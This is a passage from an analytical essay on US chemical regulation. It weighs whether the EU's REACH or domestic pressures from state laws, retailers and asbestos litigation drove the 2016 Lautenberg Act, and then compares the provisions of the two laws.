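### Strategy as well as market size

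Pasquier argues that Bradford's conditions explain only part of this. The EU drew power from a large market, the capacity to police it, and products whose sellers could not easily leave, but Pasquier thinks this power worked slowly. In 2003 no company had yet paid for a REACH dossier, so none had a stake in the law's survival, and nearly every major trading partner opposed it. The EU needed a political strategy to get through those years. It invited critics into the drafting, made concessions that left the core of the law alone, and phased in the deadlines so that companies could assign staff and adjust.

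After that, Pasquier argues, compliance changed what companies wanted. By 2008 technical staff could tell their directors that registration was on track, so the directors worried less and put less pressure on their governments and trade associations to do something about REACH. They mostly concluded that REACH was permanent and looked for a way to adapt to it. Few seem to have reasoned like the exporters in the California effect, who want their rivals to bear the same costs. In 2009 the ACC, which had helped run the campaign against REACH, published principles for reforming TSCA.

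Pasquier mainly compares chemicals with genetically modified crops. The EU had the same large market in that case and was similarly cautious, but other countries did not follow it and rival standards emerged. Market size alone therefore can't explain why the outcome for chemicals was different. This is a fair point, but the two cases also differ in cost, since registering a solvent was cheap for a large exporter and keeping two kinds of maize apart was not.

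This is a convincing account of how REACH survived, but it doesn't fully explain the American law, because a company can stop fighting a European rule without asking Congress for a similar one. Pasquier concedes that domestic politics remained important in the United States, and relies partly on timing to make the connection, since the ACC published its principles as its members were preparing for the 2010 deadline. Others disagree about the result. Six months before the Lautenberg Act passed, Botos (2015) concluded in *Industrial Chemical Regulation in the European Union and the United States* that the attempt to export REACH to the United States had failed. As a Hungarian REACH consultant, Botos had no obvious reason to play down the European law's influence. Botos had also worked on a 2011 study of what American lawmakers could learn from REACH, which the ACC, Dow and DuPont helped to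 fund, and took this funding as a sign that the industry was then open to a workable version of REACH.

### What American officials said about trade

Lisa Jackson, President Obama's first EPA administrator, went to Paris in late May 2009 to co-lead the American delegation at an OECD meeting. She told reporters there was "some likelihood" of a new US chemicals law. According to Pasquier, who cites the newsletter Risk Policy Report, she gave international commercial pressure inspired by REACH as the reason.

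This is the most direct statement on record, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the quoted words concern only the likelihood of a law, and the link to REACH is a paraphrase. Jackson was also speaking at an international meeting, where a visiting official has good reason to mention cooperation with Europe.

Four months later, Jackson (2009) announced the administration's principles for reform in *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club of San Francisco* without mentioning REACH or the EU. Jackson's reasons this time were that TSCA had proved inadequate, parents were anxious about what was in baby bottles and toys, and chemical producers worried about a patchwork of state laws. Jackson came closest to discussing trade when saying that the industry wanted the United States to lead the world in managing chemical risks and "not fall further behind".

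Others did make the trade argument in Washington. In July 2010 Richard Denison told a House subcommittee that Waxman's bill would bring American standards up to those of the industry's major markets. In March 2014 David McCarthy, a senior Republican aide in the House, argued that closing the gap between TSCA and other countries' laws would help American exporters. That same month Cal Dooley, then head of the ACC, argued instead that the United States had to show the right path to other countries planning to write or amend their chemical laws. Some had already followed the EU, including South Korea, which adopted a law closely resembling REACH in 2013.

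Dooley's remark suggests that REACH influenced American industry as a competing model for other countries' laws. If the United States could offer only a 1976 law that hardly anyone defended, more countries would copy REACH, and American exporters would face its rules in Asia as well as in Europe. That gives the ACC a trade reason to want TSCA reformed, but into a law unlike REACH. Dooley also made the remark the year after Lautenberg and Vitter introduced their bipartisan bill.

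It is easier to document that Europe's example persuaded Americans than that Europe pressured them. Arnold & Porter's *Has the Chemical Regulatory Reform Freight Train* (2010), a law firm's note to clients, says that progress with REACH abroad had helped make a credible case that American law was overdue for an overhaul. But to explain why industry itself had come to see a benefit in federal action, the note points to state laws.

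### The transatlantic trade talks

The EU and the United States could bargain directly over chemicals in the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), which they began negotiating in 2013. The talks would have been the obvious place for the EU to ask for a stricter TSCA in return for something the Americans wanted.

It didn't ask. The EU's published position, as Food Packaging Forum summarises it, was that the two systems differed too much for either harmonisation or mutual recognition, under which each side would accept the other's approvals. The EU proposed cooperation in four areas instead:

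- choosing which chemicals to assess first, and how to test them;
- classifying and labelling chemicals;
- spotting new risks;
- sharing data while protecting trade secrets.

Even this cooperation was to be loose. In a restricted negotiating paper of September 2014, the European Union (2014) proposed that each side answer the other's comments on its plans. Neither side would have to stop or suspend anything, and either could decline to take part in the other's procedures. Some American campaigners still thought the cooperation went too far. In July 2014 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2014) published a letter dismissing the chemical proposals as driven by industry and of no help to regulators.

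The talks stopped at the end of 2016 without an agreement. Congress had passed the Lautenberg Act that June, so the act cannot have been a concession made in exchange for a deal. European diplomats at the WTO weren't pressing for American reform either. In November 2011 they complained that the United States had not notified the committee of an early House bill to overhaul TSCA, which they treated as a possible trade barrier, much as the Americans had treated REACH.

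### No penalty for keeping the old law

Trade pressure can force a country to change its law when access to a market depends on that law. EU data protection rules, for example, restrict transfers of personal data to a country unless the Commission finds that country's protections adequate or the company sending the data provides its own safeguards. A government whose law falls short therefore puts its companies at a disadvantage.

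REACH has no such test. It requires a company to report what it knows about its substance, regardless of the law in the country where the company made it. The Ohio company could sell its solvent in Germany once someone had registered it, even though EPA had no data on the solvent and could hardly get any. American exporters met the 2010 and 2013 deadlines while TSCA remained as the asbestos ruling had left it, and the EU never threatened to shut them out unless Congress acted.

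## The case that American politics produced the 2016 law

TSCA's weakness did not hurt American chemical companies in Europe, but by the 2000s it was hurting them at home. People who had stopped expecting EPA to protect them turned to state legislatures, retailers and the courts, any of which could cost a company more than EPA ever had. If domestic politics explains the Lautenberg Act, industry went to Congress for relief from those pressures, then spent years negotiating the terms with Democrats who wanted an effective law.

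### An agency that could not clear a chemical

EPA's weakness was also a problem for chemical companies, because the agency could not clear an old chemical any more than it could ban one. Pasquier, who interviewed company lobbyists and congressional staff about the reform, notes that when parents worried about something in a toy, manufacturers could not answer that independent scientists had reviewed it. They could cite Responsible Care, the voluntary safety programme the industry had set up after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, but fewer people were willing to take the industry's word after the chemical scandals of the 1990s.

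Money was part of the problem. *Better Living Through Chemicals (Regulation)?* (Bach, 2014), a law review article, cites former EPA officials who said the agency had 900 people to evaluate 500 to 600 pesticide chemicals and 350 for a toxics inventory of some 85,000. Steve Owens, who ran EPA's toxics office from 2009 to 2011, told senators at a July 2013 hearing that TSCA should stand for "Toxic Substances Conversation Act" (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Strengthening Public Health Protections by Addressing Toxic Chemical Threats*, 2015).

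### States, shops and asbestos lawyers

In 1986, 63 percent of California voters approved Proposition 65. It requires the state to list chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm, about 800 of them by 2014, and requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to one. The business has to prove that a warning is unnecessary. It can owe up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue to enforce the law. So an American law put the burden of proof on companies twenty years before REACH, though only on whether a warning was needed.

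Many companies changed their products instead of printing the Proposition 65 warning. Bach credits the law with taking trichloroethylene out of most correction fluids, toluene out of many nail products and lead foil off wine bottles. The effects also reached other states. Senator Barbara Boxer of California told the 2013 hearing that when the state found lead in baby bibs in 2007, shops across the country stopped selling them.

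Other states followed. By one count, 18 states passed 71 chemical safety laws between 2003 and 2011. Rothschild's total of more than 1,100 uses a much broader count. Thirty-one states eventually restricted mercury, 17 restricted lead, and 12 restricted a family of flame retardants. Some went beyond single chemicals. Washington State made manufacturers of children's products report any chemicals of high concern in them, and in 2013 California began requiring companies to look for safer alternatives to such chemicals in certain consumer goods. Legislators in 39 states filed or refiled at least 442 more bills in 2014.

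Mark Duvall, a lawyer with chemical industry clients, told the senators that manufacturers generally can't vary a product's contents by state, so a restriction in one state in effect becomes a national standard. Non-divisibility holds much better here than it does for REACH registration. The Ohio solvent company can hardly sell one paint stripper in Vermont and another in New Hampshire. The economics behind the California effect therefore apply better between American states than across the Atlantic. But an exporter in Vogel's account wants its home government to match the strict rule, whereas these companies wanted a single rule and had good reason to hope it would be milder than California's.

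Carmakers made the same complaint. Their trade association told a House subcommittee that it wanted a strong federal system to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *House Subcommittee Hearing on TSCA Highlights Weaknesses in Current Chemicals Law*. Frank Lautenberg had been introducing bills for eight years by 2013, so alarm over California's rule on alternatives can't fully explain that year's Senate bill. But ACC Docket (a magazine for company lawyers, unrelated to the American Chemistry Council) traces the bill directly to that alarm, which shows what corporate lawyers thought had changed.

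Retailers restricted some chemicals without a law requiring them to. Campaigns over lead in toys and bisphenol A in baby bottles led Walmart and other large chains to make suppliers promise to reduce or remove particular hazards. In 2011 Ernie Rosenberg, head of the American Cleaning Institute, which represents soap and detergent makers, complained of "retailers that are regulators, like Wal-Mart and Target". He said that brands would often drop a chemical even when nobody had shown that it was dangerous. A manufacturer can challenge an EPA ban in court, as the asbestos companies did, but it has no such remedy when a retailer rejects a chemical.

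The asbestos companies did worse in front of juries. Lawsuits led Johns-Manville, W.R. Grace and Armstrong to file for bankruptcy, and people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, kept suing after the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's ban. Pasquier's interviewees say that chemical executives dreaded a "new asbestos", an everyday substance that would bring mass lawsuits like those over asbestos. This fear is harder to verify than chemical companies' complaints about state laws, which they made publicly and repeatedly, because the evidence for it is private recollection. But it is plausible, and it would explain why a company might want EPA to rule on its products.

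### Private talks and ten principles

During the 2000s, officials from DuPont, Dow, Procter & Gamble and the German companies BASF and Bayer began meeting privately with environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, Greenpeace, WWF and the Environmental Working Group. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund became the main figure on the campaigners' side. The meetings were informal at first but later had a regular schedule and agendas. Pasquier's sources say the participants settled the basic design of what became the Lautenberg Act before the presidential election of November 2008. This is a large claim from people who attended the meetings, so it deserves some caution.

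These officials were a minority in their industry. Senior staff at the ACC and influential members of its board wanted to block reform or, failing that, delay it. Several people vividly remembered the distrust between the two camps. In Pasquier's account, the balance changed because Democrats won Congress in 2006 and the White House in 2008, and because of a feeling that the industry had to "get in front" of its public image.

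On 4 August 2009 the ACC published ten principles for modernising TSCA. Its president, Cal Dooley, presented them in Washington beside executives from Dow and other companies, as Environmental Protection's *American Chemistry Council Calls for TSCA Overhaul* (2009) reports. The ACC said that EPA should rank chemicals by priority and evaluate them within set times, and that companies should give EPA the information it needed to do so. It also wanted EPA to have enough staff and money. A duty to supply that information would have ended the catch-22 over testing, but the ACC did not concede that every chemical needed a file before it could go on sale.

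The same day, Denison (2009) welcomed the industry's principles as a move beyond rhetoric, then listed three main differences between them and the nine-point platform of Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a coalition of campaign groups. In December, Dooley wrote to the Senate committee that EPA's six principles were in "substantial agreement" with the industry's, according to Chemical Online's *ACC Reacts To Senate Hearing On TSCA Modernization* (2009).

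None of the ACC's ten principles mentions state law, which is some evidence against the view that industry wanted preemption above all. But the ACC may not have wanted to open with its least popular demand, and its response to the next two bills suggests that it didn't.

### Why the Democratic bills failed

Lautenberg and Boxer had introduced their first bill to overhaul TSCA in 2005, the year before the EU adopted REACH. They tried again in 2008. Bach, who compares all of Lautenberg's bills, finds the same few ideas throughout. A chemical would have to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm that counted exposure from every source, with special protection for children and other vulnerable groups. EPA would have deadlines, and states could go further than EPA.

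Lautenberg's April 2010 bill would have required EPA to list 300 priority chemicals and their makers to prove them safe or face restrictions. It had no co-sponsors. In the House, Henry Waxman and Bobby Rush held ten sessions with industry, campaigners and others before introducing their version in July. At the hearing that followed, Dooley objected that each company would have to assess all exposure to its chemical, including exposure from other companies' products. Denison replied that this would be EPA's job. The National Association of Manufacturers, retailers and makers of consumer goods sided with the ACC, as did most of the companies in the private talks. Joe Barton, the senior Republican on the full committee, doubted that Congress would do more in an election year than renew TSCA unchanged.

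Pasquier thinks the companies could have had a law then. If they had told a few moderate senators that they could accept Waxman's bill, it would probably have passed. They bet that a later Congress would offer better terms, and in November 2010 the Republicans won the House. Nobody can test this, and Congress had been busy with the financial crisis and health care. But the companies' choice is hard to reconcile with the California effect. In July 2010 the first REACH deadline was four months away, and large exporters were finishing the dossiers that a strict American law would have forced on their rivals, yet they opposed the strict bill in front of them.

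In February 2011 Dooley told a Senate subcommittee that the ACC supported modernising the law (Dooley, *It's Time to Modernize TSCA*, 2011). When Lautenberg introduced a revised bill in April, Dooley thanked him for his leadership and promised to study it (*ACC Responds To Introduction of Senator Lautenberg's Chemical Safety Legislation*, 2011). No Republican signed on to the bill. The Senate environment committee, which Boxer chaired, approved it on 25 July 2012 on a party-line vote. According to a memorandum by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (*Safe Chemicals Act of 2013*, 2013), Republicans were angry that the committee was voting at all, because Lautenberg had earlier agreed to negotiate a new proposal with them.

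Denison (2012) argued in *The new Safe Chemicals Act fulfills every detail of ACC's 10 "Principles"* that the committee's version matched every item on the ACC's own list, although this was not apparent from the ACC's comments. Denison was campaigning for the bill and may have overstated the match. If he was even roughly right, the ACC was objecting to things that its published list did not cover. The bill still had the stricter safety standard and left the states free to go beyond EPA. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, persuaded Lautenberg not to seek a full Senate vote that summer.

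### The Lautenberg–Vitter bill

David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, had published his own principles in early 2011, and Republican leaders asked him to see what he and Lautenberg could agree on. Lautenberg's staff signalled that they could be flexible about trade secrets, an issue that had divided companies and campaigners. After the November 2012 elections, Democrats held the White House and the Senate and Republicans held the House, so neither party could pass a bill alone. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, then got Vitter to promise that his staff would keep working with Lautenberg's until they had something the ACC could accept.

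In April 2013 Lautenberg reintroduced his old bill with Boxer. In May he introduced another one with Vitter. Twenty-six senators backed the new bill, thirteen from each party. The two bills differed most on these points, as Bach and the witnesses at the July hearing describe them:

| | Lautenberg–Boxer, April 2013 | Lautenberg–Vitter, May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable certainty of no harm | No unreasonable risk |
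| Cost | Does not count | Counts when EPA decides how to restrict a chemical |
| Deadlines for EPA | Yes | None |
| State law | States may go further than EPA | EPA's decisions override state restrictions, and states can't add new ones once EPA gives a chemical high priority |

In return, Lautenberg got most of what EPA needed. The bill removed the "least burdensome" test that had defeated the asbestos rule. It required EPA to review all existing chemicals, let it order tests without writing a formal rule, and required it to find a new chemical likely to be safe before anyone could sell it. Denison testified for the bill mainly for these reasons. But Ken Cook of the Environmental Working Group, which had taken part in the private talks, said, "I don't know if this is a retreat or a rout". Manufacturers were delighted. Rosenberg, of the soap makers, called the bill "a better alternative to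 50 state-level regulations".

Lautenberg's death in early June left the bill without its main Democrat. Tom Udall of New Mexico took over after Kirsten Gillibrand of New York declined.

### Boxer's objection and Fisher's testimony

Boxer chaired the committee, so the bill could not move without her. At the hearing on 31 July 2013 she produced letters against it from state officials, asbestos victims and 34 legal experts. The attorneys general of nine states, including California, had objected to preemption. Daniel Rosenberg of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said that by giving a chemical high priority, EPA would be telling the states to stop acting on it, possibly years before EPA proposed any protection itself. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, warned that if EPA found a chemical safe, state judges and juries could no longer find otherwise. Even Gillibrand,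 a co-sponsor, called preemption a "non-starter".

Boxer's stated reason for resisting the bill seems sufficient to explain her resistance. California had the most active chemical laws in the country, and the bill threatened to freeze or undo some of them. Some of Pasquier's interviewees instead attributed her resistance to her ties with trial lawyers, who stood to lose if the EPA found a chemical safe.

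Linda Fisher of DuPont, who had run EPA's toxics office under the first President Bush, spoke for the other side. She said that without effective federal regulation, companies faced "State by State, chemical by chemical bans and restrictions", which made business difficult and uncertain. Customers were also imposing their own bans, which subjected the industry to "private regulations". The written version, *Statement of Linda J. Fisher* (2013), adds that retailers' restrictions seldom have the scientific rigour or openness of a regulatory process. It also reports that DuPont spent about $85 million a year on product regulation and voluntary safety work worldwide, with 623 staff.

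Fisher cited laws in the EU, Canada, China, Korea and Turkey, and concluded that EPA needed the tools to become a global leader. But she named the states and customers as the sources of disruption to DuPont's business. The industry also had a new motive unrelated to regulation. Cheap natural gas from fracking had set off a building boom, and Senator James Inhofe, a Republican, told the hearing that chemical manufacturers had announced $72 billion of investment in the United States. Companies about to invest that much in American plants had an obvious interest in knowing what they could sell.

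In November 2013 Dooley urged a House subcommittee to take up the joint bill, which the ACC's press release, *ACC to Congress* (2013), calls a historic compromise. Denison also testified for it but said it needed significant changes. Boxer still would not advance the bill.

### Eleven senators and an election

In February 2014 Tom Carper of Delaware and ten other Democratic senators listed nine changes they wanted in exchange for their support. The changes included requiring EPA to judge safety on health and environmental risk without regard to cost, protect vulnerable groups, and meet enforceable deadlines, and giving it dedicated money from fees. Pasquier's summary of the nine changes does not include preemption.

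The letter was useful because it set out the changes that wavering Democrats wanted in return for their support. Until then they could only say that they had concerns, and they were wary of crossing Boxer. Now the staffs of Udall and Vitter had a list to work through, checking each change with the ACC. But talks with Boxer broke down that September, and the bill stayed blocked until the Republicans won the Senate in November 2014. Inhofe then took over the committee, and Boxer became its senior Democrat. In January she announced that she would not run again.

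The Republicans had 54 seats and needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they still needed Democrats. Udall and Vitter introduced their revised bill, now named after Lautenberg, in March 2015. Boxer and Edward Markey of Massachusetts offered a stricter rival, which never left committee. In April the committee amended the Udall–Vitter bill along the lines of Carper's letter, and four more Democrats, including Carper, signed on. Gillibrand instead joined Boxer in a dissent from the committee's report.

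### Fees in exchange for preemption

The deal that held the coalition together took shape early in 2015. Industry would pay EPA higher fees, and in return Congress would give federal decisions more power over state ones. TSCA had contained a preemption clause since 1976, but it took effect only when EPA regulated a chemical, and EPA hardly ever did. Without the fees to fund chemical evaluations, EPA would still displace almost no state laws, even under a stronger clause.

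Suppose Vermont has banned the Ohio company's solvent in paint strippers and several other states are considering a ban. Under the bargain, the company helps pay for an EPA evaluation. If EPA finds no unreasonable risk in that use, no more states may ban it, and the company has an official finding to show Walmart. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, which may well happen, the company must obey a federal restriction, but generally only that one instead of a dozen state ones.

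Democrats got EPA a source of money that did not depend entirely on the yearly budget fight, something EPA had wanted since 2009. According to Schmidt, fees under the final act may cover about a quarter of the cost of the main programmes. A manufacturer that asks EPA to evaluate its own chemical generally pays the whole cost. The companies got less preemption than the 2013 bill would have given them, because Congress left in place Proposition 65 and any action a state had taken before 22 April 2016. Lawmakers had argued over preemption for three years, and people on several sides told Schmidt it was the hardest issue.

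This is the strongest evidence for the domestic explanation. The industry agreed to finance its own regulator in return for relief from state laws, which is better evidence of what it wanted than lobbyists' complaints about those laws.

### The votes

The House acted first, and its Energy and Commerce Committee approved a shorter bill on 3 June 2015 with no votes against. Keller and Heckman's *TSCA Modernization Act Hearing* (2015), a law firm's note, records one abstention, by Anna Eshoo of California, who wanted narrower preemption. The full House passed the bill on 23 June by 398 votes to 1, with 34 members not voting, according to the Congressional Record's *TSCA Modernization Act of 2015* (2015). The one vote against was from Tom McClintock, a California Republican who thought the bill gave EPA "sweeping new powers", as PlasticsToday (2015) reports.

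The Senate passed its own text by voice vote in December. The two chambers then negotiated in private for months, largely over preemption, until Inhofe and Boxer reached a deal in May 2016. The House approved the result on 24 May by 403 votes to 12. ProPublica's *House Vote 238* counts nine Democrats and three Republicans against, including Democrats from California and Maine, two of the states with the most to lose from preemption. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky briefly held up the bill before the Senate passed it on 7 June without a roll call. *Congress Sends Chemical Safety Reform Legislation to Be Signed into Law*, a law-firm client note by McGahren and Jordan, lists state regulation and market demand among the drivers of the reform, but also "effective policy reforms in other countries".

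### What this history leaves to REACH

Anyone who thinks REACH mattered can accept nearly all of this and still ask why it happened when it did. Proposition 65 dates from 1986, the asbestos ruling from 1991, and the asbestos lawsuits from even earlier. The ACC and its predecessor faced all of them for years without asking Congress for a new law. In Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *ASC Lauds House for Passing TSCA Reform Legislation*, the head of the Adhesive and Sealant Council says that his group, the ACC and a few others began pressing for reform in 2008. That was the year after REACH took effect, when companies were preparing their first registrations.

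The point is fair, but too much else changed in the same few years. Most of the state laws were new, retailers had only recently begun to set their own rules, and the Democrats had just taken Congress. Bach argues that state and foreign laws together made federal regulation attractive to industry, but doesn't try to separate the causes. Two of the five companies in the private talks were German, so they were subject to REACH at home.

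REACH also gave the reformers some of their vocabulary. Lautenberg and Boxer's last bill had a category for "substances of very high concern", the European term, though the joint bill a month later sorted chemicals into high and low priority instead. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Releases Broad Chemical Reform Principles and Seeks Industry Data* (2009) links EPA's six principles to growing pressure from reforms abroad, such as REACH. Fisher suggested that EPA draw on the thousands of REACH dossiers in Europe before ordering new tests.

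But few Americans wanted the European system itself. John Graham, co-author of the ACC-funded study of chemical laws, proposed that companies assess the risks of their own priority chemicals, much as REACH requires. Boxer compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. Denison, who had often praised REACH, thought Graham's proposal would reduce EPA to a "rubber stamp". Campaigners liked the idea of companies supplying the data, but they wanted EPA to judge it.

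REACH probably had its greatest effect by frightening the chemical industry. According to Pasquier, chemical executives agreed that they did not want an American REACH but disagreed about whether to prevent it by fighting reform or by accepting a milder version. Over time, those willing to accept a milder version won. If that is right, REACH helped persuade the companies to negotiate, but it also gave them a strong reason to keep its main features out of the act.

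## How closely the 2016 law resembles REACH

The companies got most of what they wanted. The Lautenberg Act gave EPA much stronger powers, but it does not require companies to supply safety data before they sell a chemical, which is the core of REACH. Researchers still describe the act in opposite ways. Pasquier counts it among the legal changes that REACH triggered in Europe's trading partners. Botos, writing in 2019 with John Graham and Zoltán Illés, concludes that the EU's attempt to export REACH to the United States failed. They disagree about the outcome as well as its causes.

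Most of the American entries in the table comparing the two laws come from U.S. Congress' *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016), which amends TSCA line by line. The REACH column may soon be out of date. Weizman (2026), in *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, reported in March that the Commission was planning to revise the law without the European Parliament.

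| | REACH | TSCA before 2016 | TSCA since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who generates data | Companies, for every substance they make or import above one tonne a year | Companies, if EPA first issued a rule | Companies, if EPA orders tests on a particular chemical |
| Data as a condition of sale | Yes | No | No general requirement |
| How existing chemicals come up for review | Companies register them all, and officials check a share | EPA chose, with no quota | EPA ranks them and must keep at least 20 evaluations going |
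| Safety standard | Companies show safe use; officials restrict unacceptable risks | Unreasonable risk, weighed against costs and benefits | Unreasonable risk to health or the environment alone |
| Costs | Count in authorisation and restriction | Counted in deciding whether and how to restrict | Count in deciding how to restrict, and in exemptions |
| Deadlines | Mainly for companies to register | Almost none for existing chemicals | For EPA to rank, evaluate and restrict |
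| New chemicals | Company registers, then sells | Company could sell after 90 days unless EPA objected | Company can't sell until EPA decides |
| Most hazardous substances | Open list; some need permission for each use | PCB rule ordered by Congress; no general list | Fast-track rules for one fixed group |
| Confidentiality | ECHA publishes much of the data | Most claims needed no upfront evidence | Most claims need evidence and expire after ten years |
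| Fees | Charged per registration, by tonnage | At most $2,500 a submission | About a quarter of main programme costs, up to a cap, plus evaluations that companies request |
| States or member states | Can rarely add their own restrictions | Lost power only where EPA acted | Lose power where EPA decides, and pause during some evaluations |

### Who has to produce the data

Under REACH, tonnage alone triggers a company's duty to produce data. In the United States, EPA still has to decide that it needs data on a particular chemical, but getting the data is now much easier. EPA can issue an order instead of writing a rule when it needs the information to review a new chemical or evaluate an old one. That ends the catch-22 Cleland-Hamnett described, at least for chemicals EPA has chosen to examine.

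When EPA orders tests, the law requires it to explain why it needs them, how it used the information it already had, and why it is issuing an order instead of writing a rule. It must normally start with screening tests and require more only if the results justify it. It must also give reasons for any test on vertebrate animals.

Another condition seems to have been written with REACH in mind. EPA may order tests to help it decide whether to fully evaluate an existing chemical, but it may not use them to create "a minimum information requirement of broader applicability", which is what REACH registration is. The prohibition covers only tests for setting priorities, but EPA's other new testing powers also depend on a specific need, so they offer no obvious route to a general data rule either.

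The act did require every manufacturer to tell EPA which chemicals on the TSCA inventory it had made in the ten years before the act passed. Congress added this requirement because, according to Uyesato and Bergkamp, nobody was still making many of the listed chemicals. The Ohio company had to report that it made its solvent, but it did not have to include any toxicity data.

### How EPA reviews an old chemical

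EPA must first sort existing chemicals into high and low priority, which takes nine months to a year for each one. A chemical is high priority if it may present an unreasonable risk because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure. EPA can call it low priority only if it has enough information to rule that out. If EPA has asked for more data and still can't rule it out, the chemical becomes high priority. At this step, unlike most others, missing data count against the chemical, as they do under REACH. But EPA then only starts an evaluation, and the company can keep selling the chemical in the meantime.

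In the evaluation, EPA decides whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". It must also consider groups who are more exposed or more sensitive, such as infants, pregnant women and workers. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule that removes that risk.

When EPA chooses a rule, it must publish the costs and benefits of its proposal and of at least one main alternative, and take them into account as far as practicable. This is much less than the Fifth Circuit required in the asbestos case. Congress removed the words "least burdensome" and kept "unreasonable risk", but EPA no longer weighs costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

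The act also lets EPA exempt a use for a limited time if it is critical and has no feasible safer alternative, or if a ban would seriously disrupt the economy or national security. This resembles the European test for authorisation. However, a European company needs permission once a substance is on the authorisation list, while an American company needs an exemption only after EPA has proved a risk and written a rule.

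Unlike the old law, the new one sets a limit on how long all this can take. For the Ohio solvent the limits are:

- one year to set its priority;
- three years to evaluate it;
- two years to issue a final rule;
- five years for companies to comply, or to begin phasing the solvent out.

The process can take up to eleven years, and EPA can extend it by up to two more. The act tells EPA to set compliance dates as early as practicable, but the time limits don't start until EPA picks the solvent.

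EPA had to begin evaluating ten chemicals within six months of the act and have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way within three and a half years. Whenever it finishes one, it must designate another high-priority chemical. If each evaluation takes three years, that minimum comes to about seven a year. At that rate, evaluating the 16,000 or more chemicals that EPA considered potentially worrying in 1994 would take over two thousand years. EPA can go faster than the minimum, and many of those chemicals may never need a full evaluation. EPA can leave the chemicals it doesn't evaluate without a file, whereas REACH requires a file on every substance above the threshold, though officials look closely at only some of the files.

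### New chemicals and the worst ones

The act changed the rules for new chemicals more than those for old ones. A company still gives EPA 90 days' notice, but it can no longer start production just because EPA hasn't responded. EPA must reach one of three conclusions. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can start production. If it finds that the chemical does present such a risk, it must restrict or ban it. If it doesn't have enough information to judge, or thinks there may be a risk, it must issue an order that protects people while the company does any tests EPA requires. The company can often sell the chemical under that order before the tests are finished. If EPA misses the deadline, it generally has to refund the fee, but it must still reach a decision before the company can start production.

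American law is now stricter than REACH in requiring official approval before a company can sell a new chemical. REACH requires a dossier instead, while an American company can still submit a notice with no toxicity tests and leave EPA to decide whether it needs any. The United States also had a domestic model for official approval, since it already required it for pesticides and drugs.

The act has one provision somewhat like REACH's list of substances of very high concern. It covers toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. EPA had already scored chemicals for these properties and put the worrying ones in a Work Plan, which it updated in 2014. Congress gave EPA three years to propose rules for the chemicals that scored worst and another 18 months to finish them, and did not require it to evaluate the risks first. The rules had to reduce exposure as far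 as practicable.

So for this group Congress acted on a chemical's properties, as the EU does, instead of waiting for proof of risk in each use. But the EU can keep adding substances to its list, which also covers carcinogens. The American provision applied once, to chemicals already in the 2014 Work Plan, and excluded metals. A manufacturer could take a chemical off the fast track by requesting a full evaluation within 90 days of the act's passage. Carcinogens outside this group get no fast track, although EPA must give preference to some of them when it chooses what to evaluate.

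### Trade secrets and fees

A company that wants EPA to keep information secret must now state that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm, and must justify most such claims. Protection generally lasts ten years, after which the company must justify it again. The first of these claims begin to expire in 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. EPA must check nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of most others. If EPA bans a chemical, it presumes that the protection no longer applies.

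The old law capped fees at $2,500, or $100 for a small business. EPA can now recover up to a quarter of its main programme costs, with a cap of $25 million that is later adjusted for inflation. Companies that request an evaluation pay its full cost separately, or half if the chemical is on the Work Plan. EPA cannot charge fees in a year when Congress gives the programme less than it did in 2014, so Congress can't use fees to replace public money.

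EPA's power to collect TSCA fees was due to lapse after ten years. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* warned that the programme would then depend entirely on annual appropriations. Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an extension on 2 September as part of a stopgap spending law.

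### When federal law displaces state law

The preemption rules are the most complicated part of the act and the least European. The 1976 version, as OpenJurist's *15 USC 2617* reproduces it, began by leaving state powers alone and then made exceptions. The current section of the U.S. Code begins with what states may not do. Three kinds of EPA action now displace state law:

- If EPA formally finds that a chemical presents no unreasonable risk, or issues a final rule restricting it, states can't impose or keep their own restrictions.
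- If EPA requires companies to develop information about a chemical, states can't require work that would probably produce the same information.
- If EPA requires notice of a significant new use, states can't require notice of that use too.

Each limit on state law takes effect only when EPA's own action does, and covers only what that action covers. If EPA evaluates a solvent's use in paint strippers but not in glue, Vermont loses the power to restrict it in paint strippers but can still ban it in glue. Labeling a chemical low-priority does not block any state law.

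The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF 2016) told its supporters that preemption applies only to restrictions and never to reporting, monitoring or disclosure. That is nearly right, but states can no longer require information that EPA already requires. EDF was more accurate in saying that EPA's decisions on new chemicals, about 700 of which enter the market each year, don't stop states from restricting those chemicals.

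The act also temporarily bars states from adopting some new restrictions before EPA has reached a decision on a chemical. Lawyers call this "pause preemption", as K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) explains. Once EPA publishes the scope of its evaluation of a high-priority chemical, no state may adopt a new restriction on the uses and risks within that scope. The pause ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or misses the deadline for it, whichever comes first. If EPA takes the full six months it has to publish the scope, the pause can last at most three years. Restrictions that a state adopted before the scope came out stay in force during the pause.

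The pause on state laws doesn't apply when a manufacturer requested the evaluation, so a company can't trigger a pause just by paying for an evaluation. But Congress did respond to companies' complaint about states by requiring EPA, when it chooses among manufacturers' requests, to favour chemicals on which state restrictions could significantly affect interstate commerce, health or the environment.

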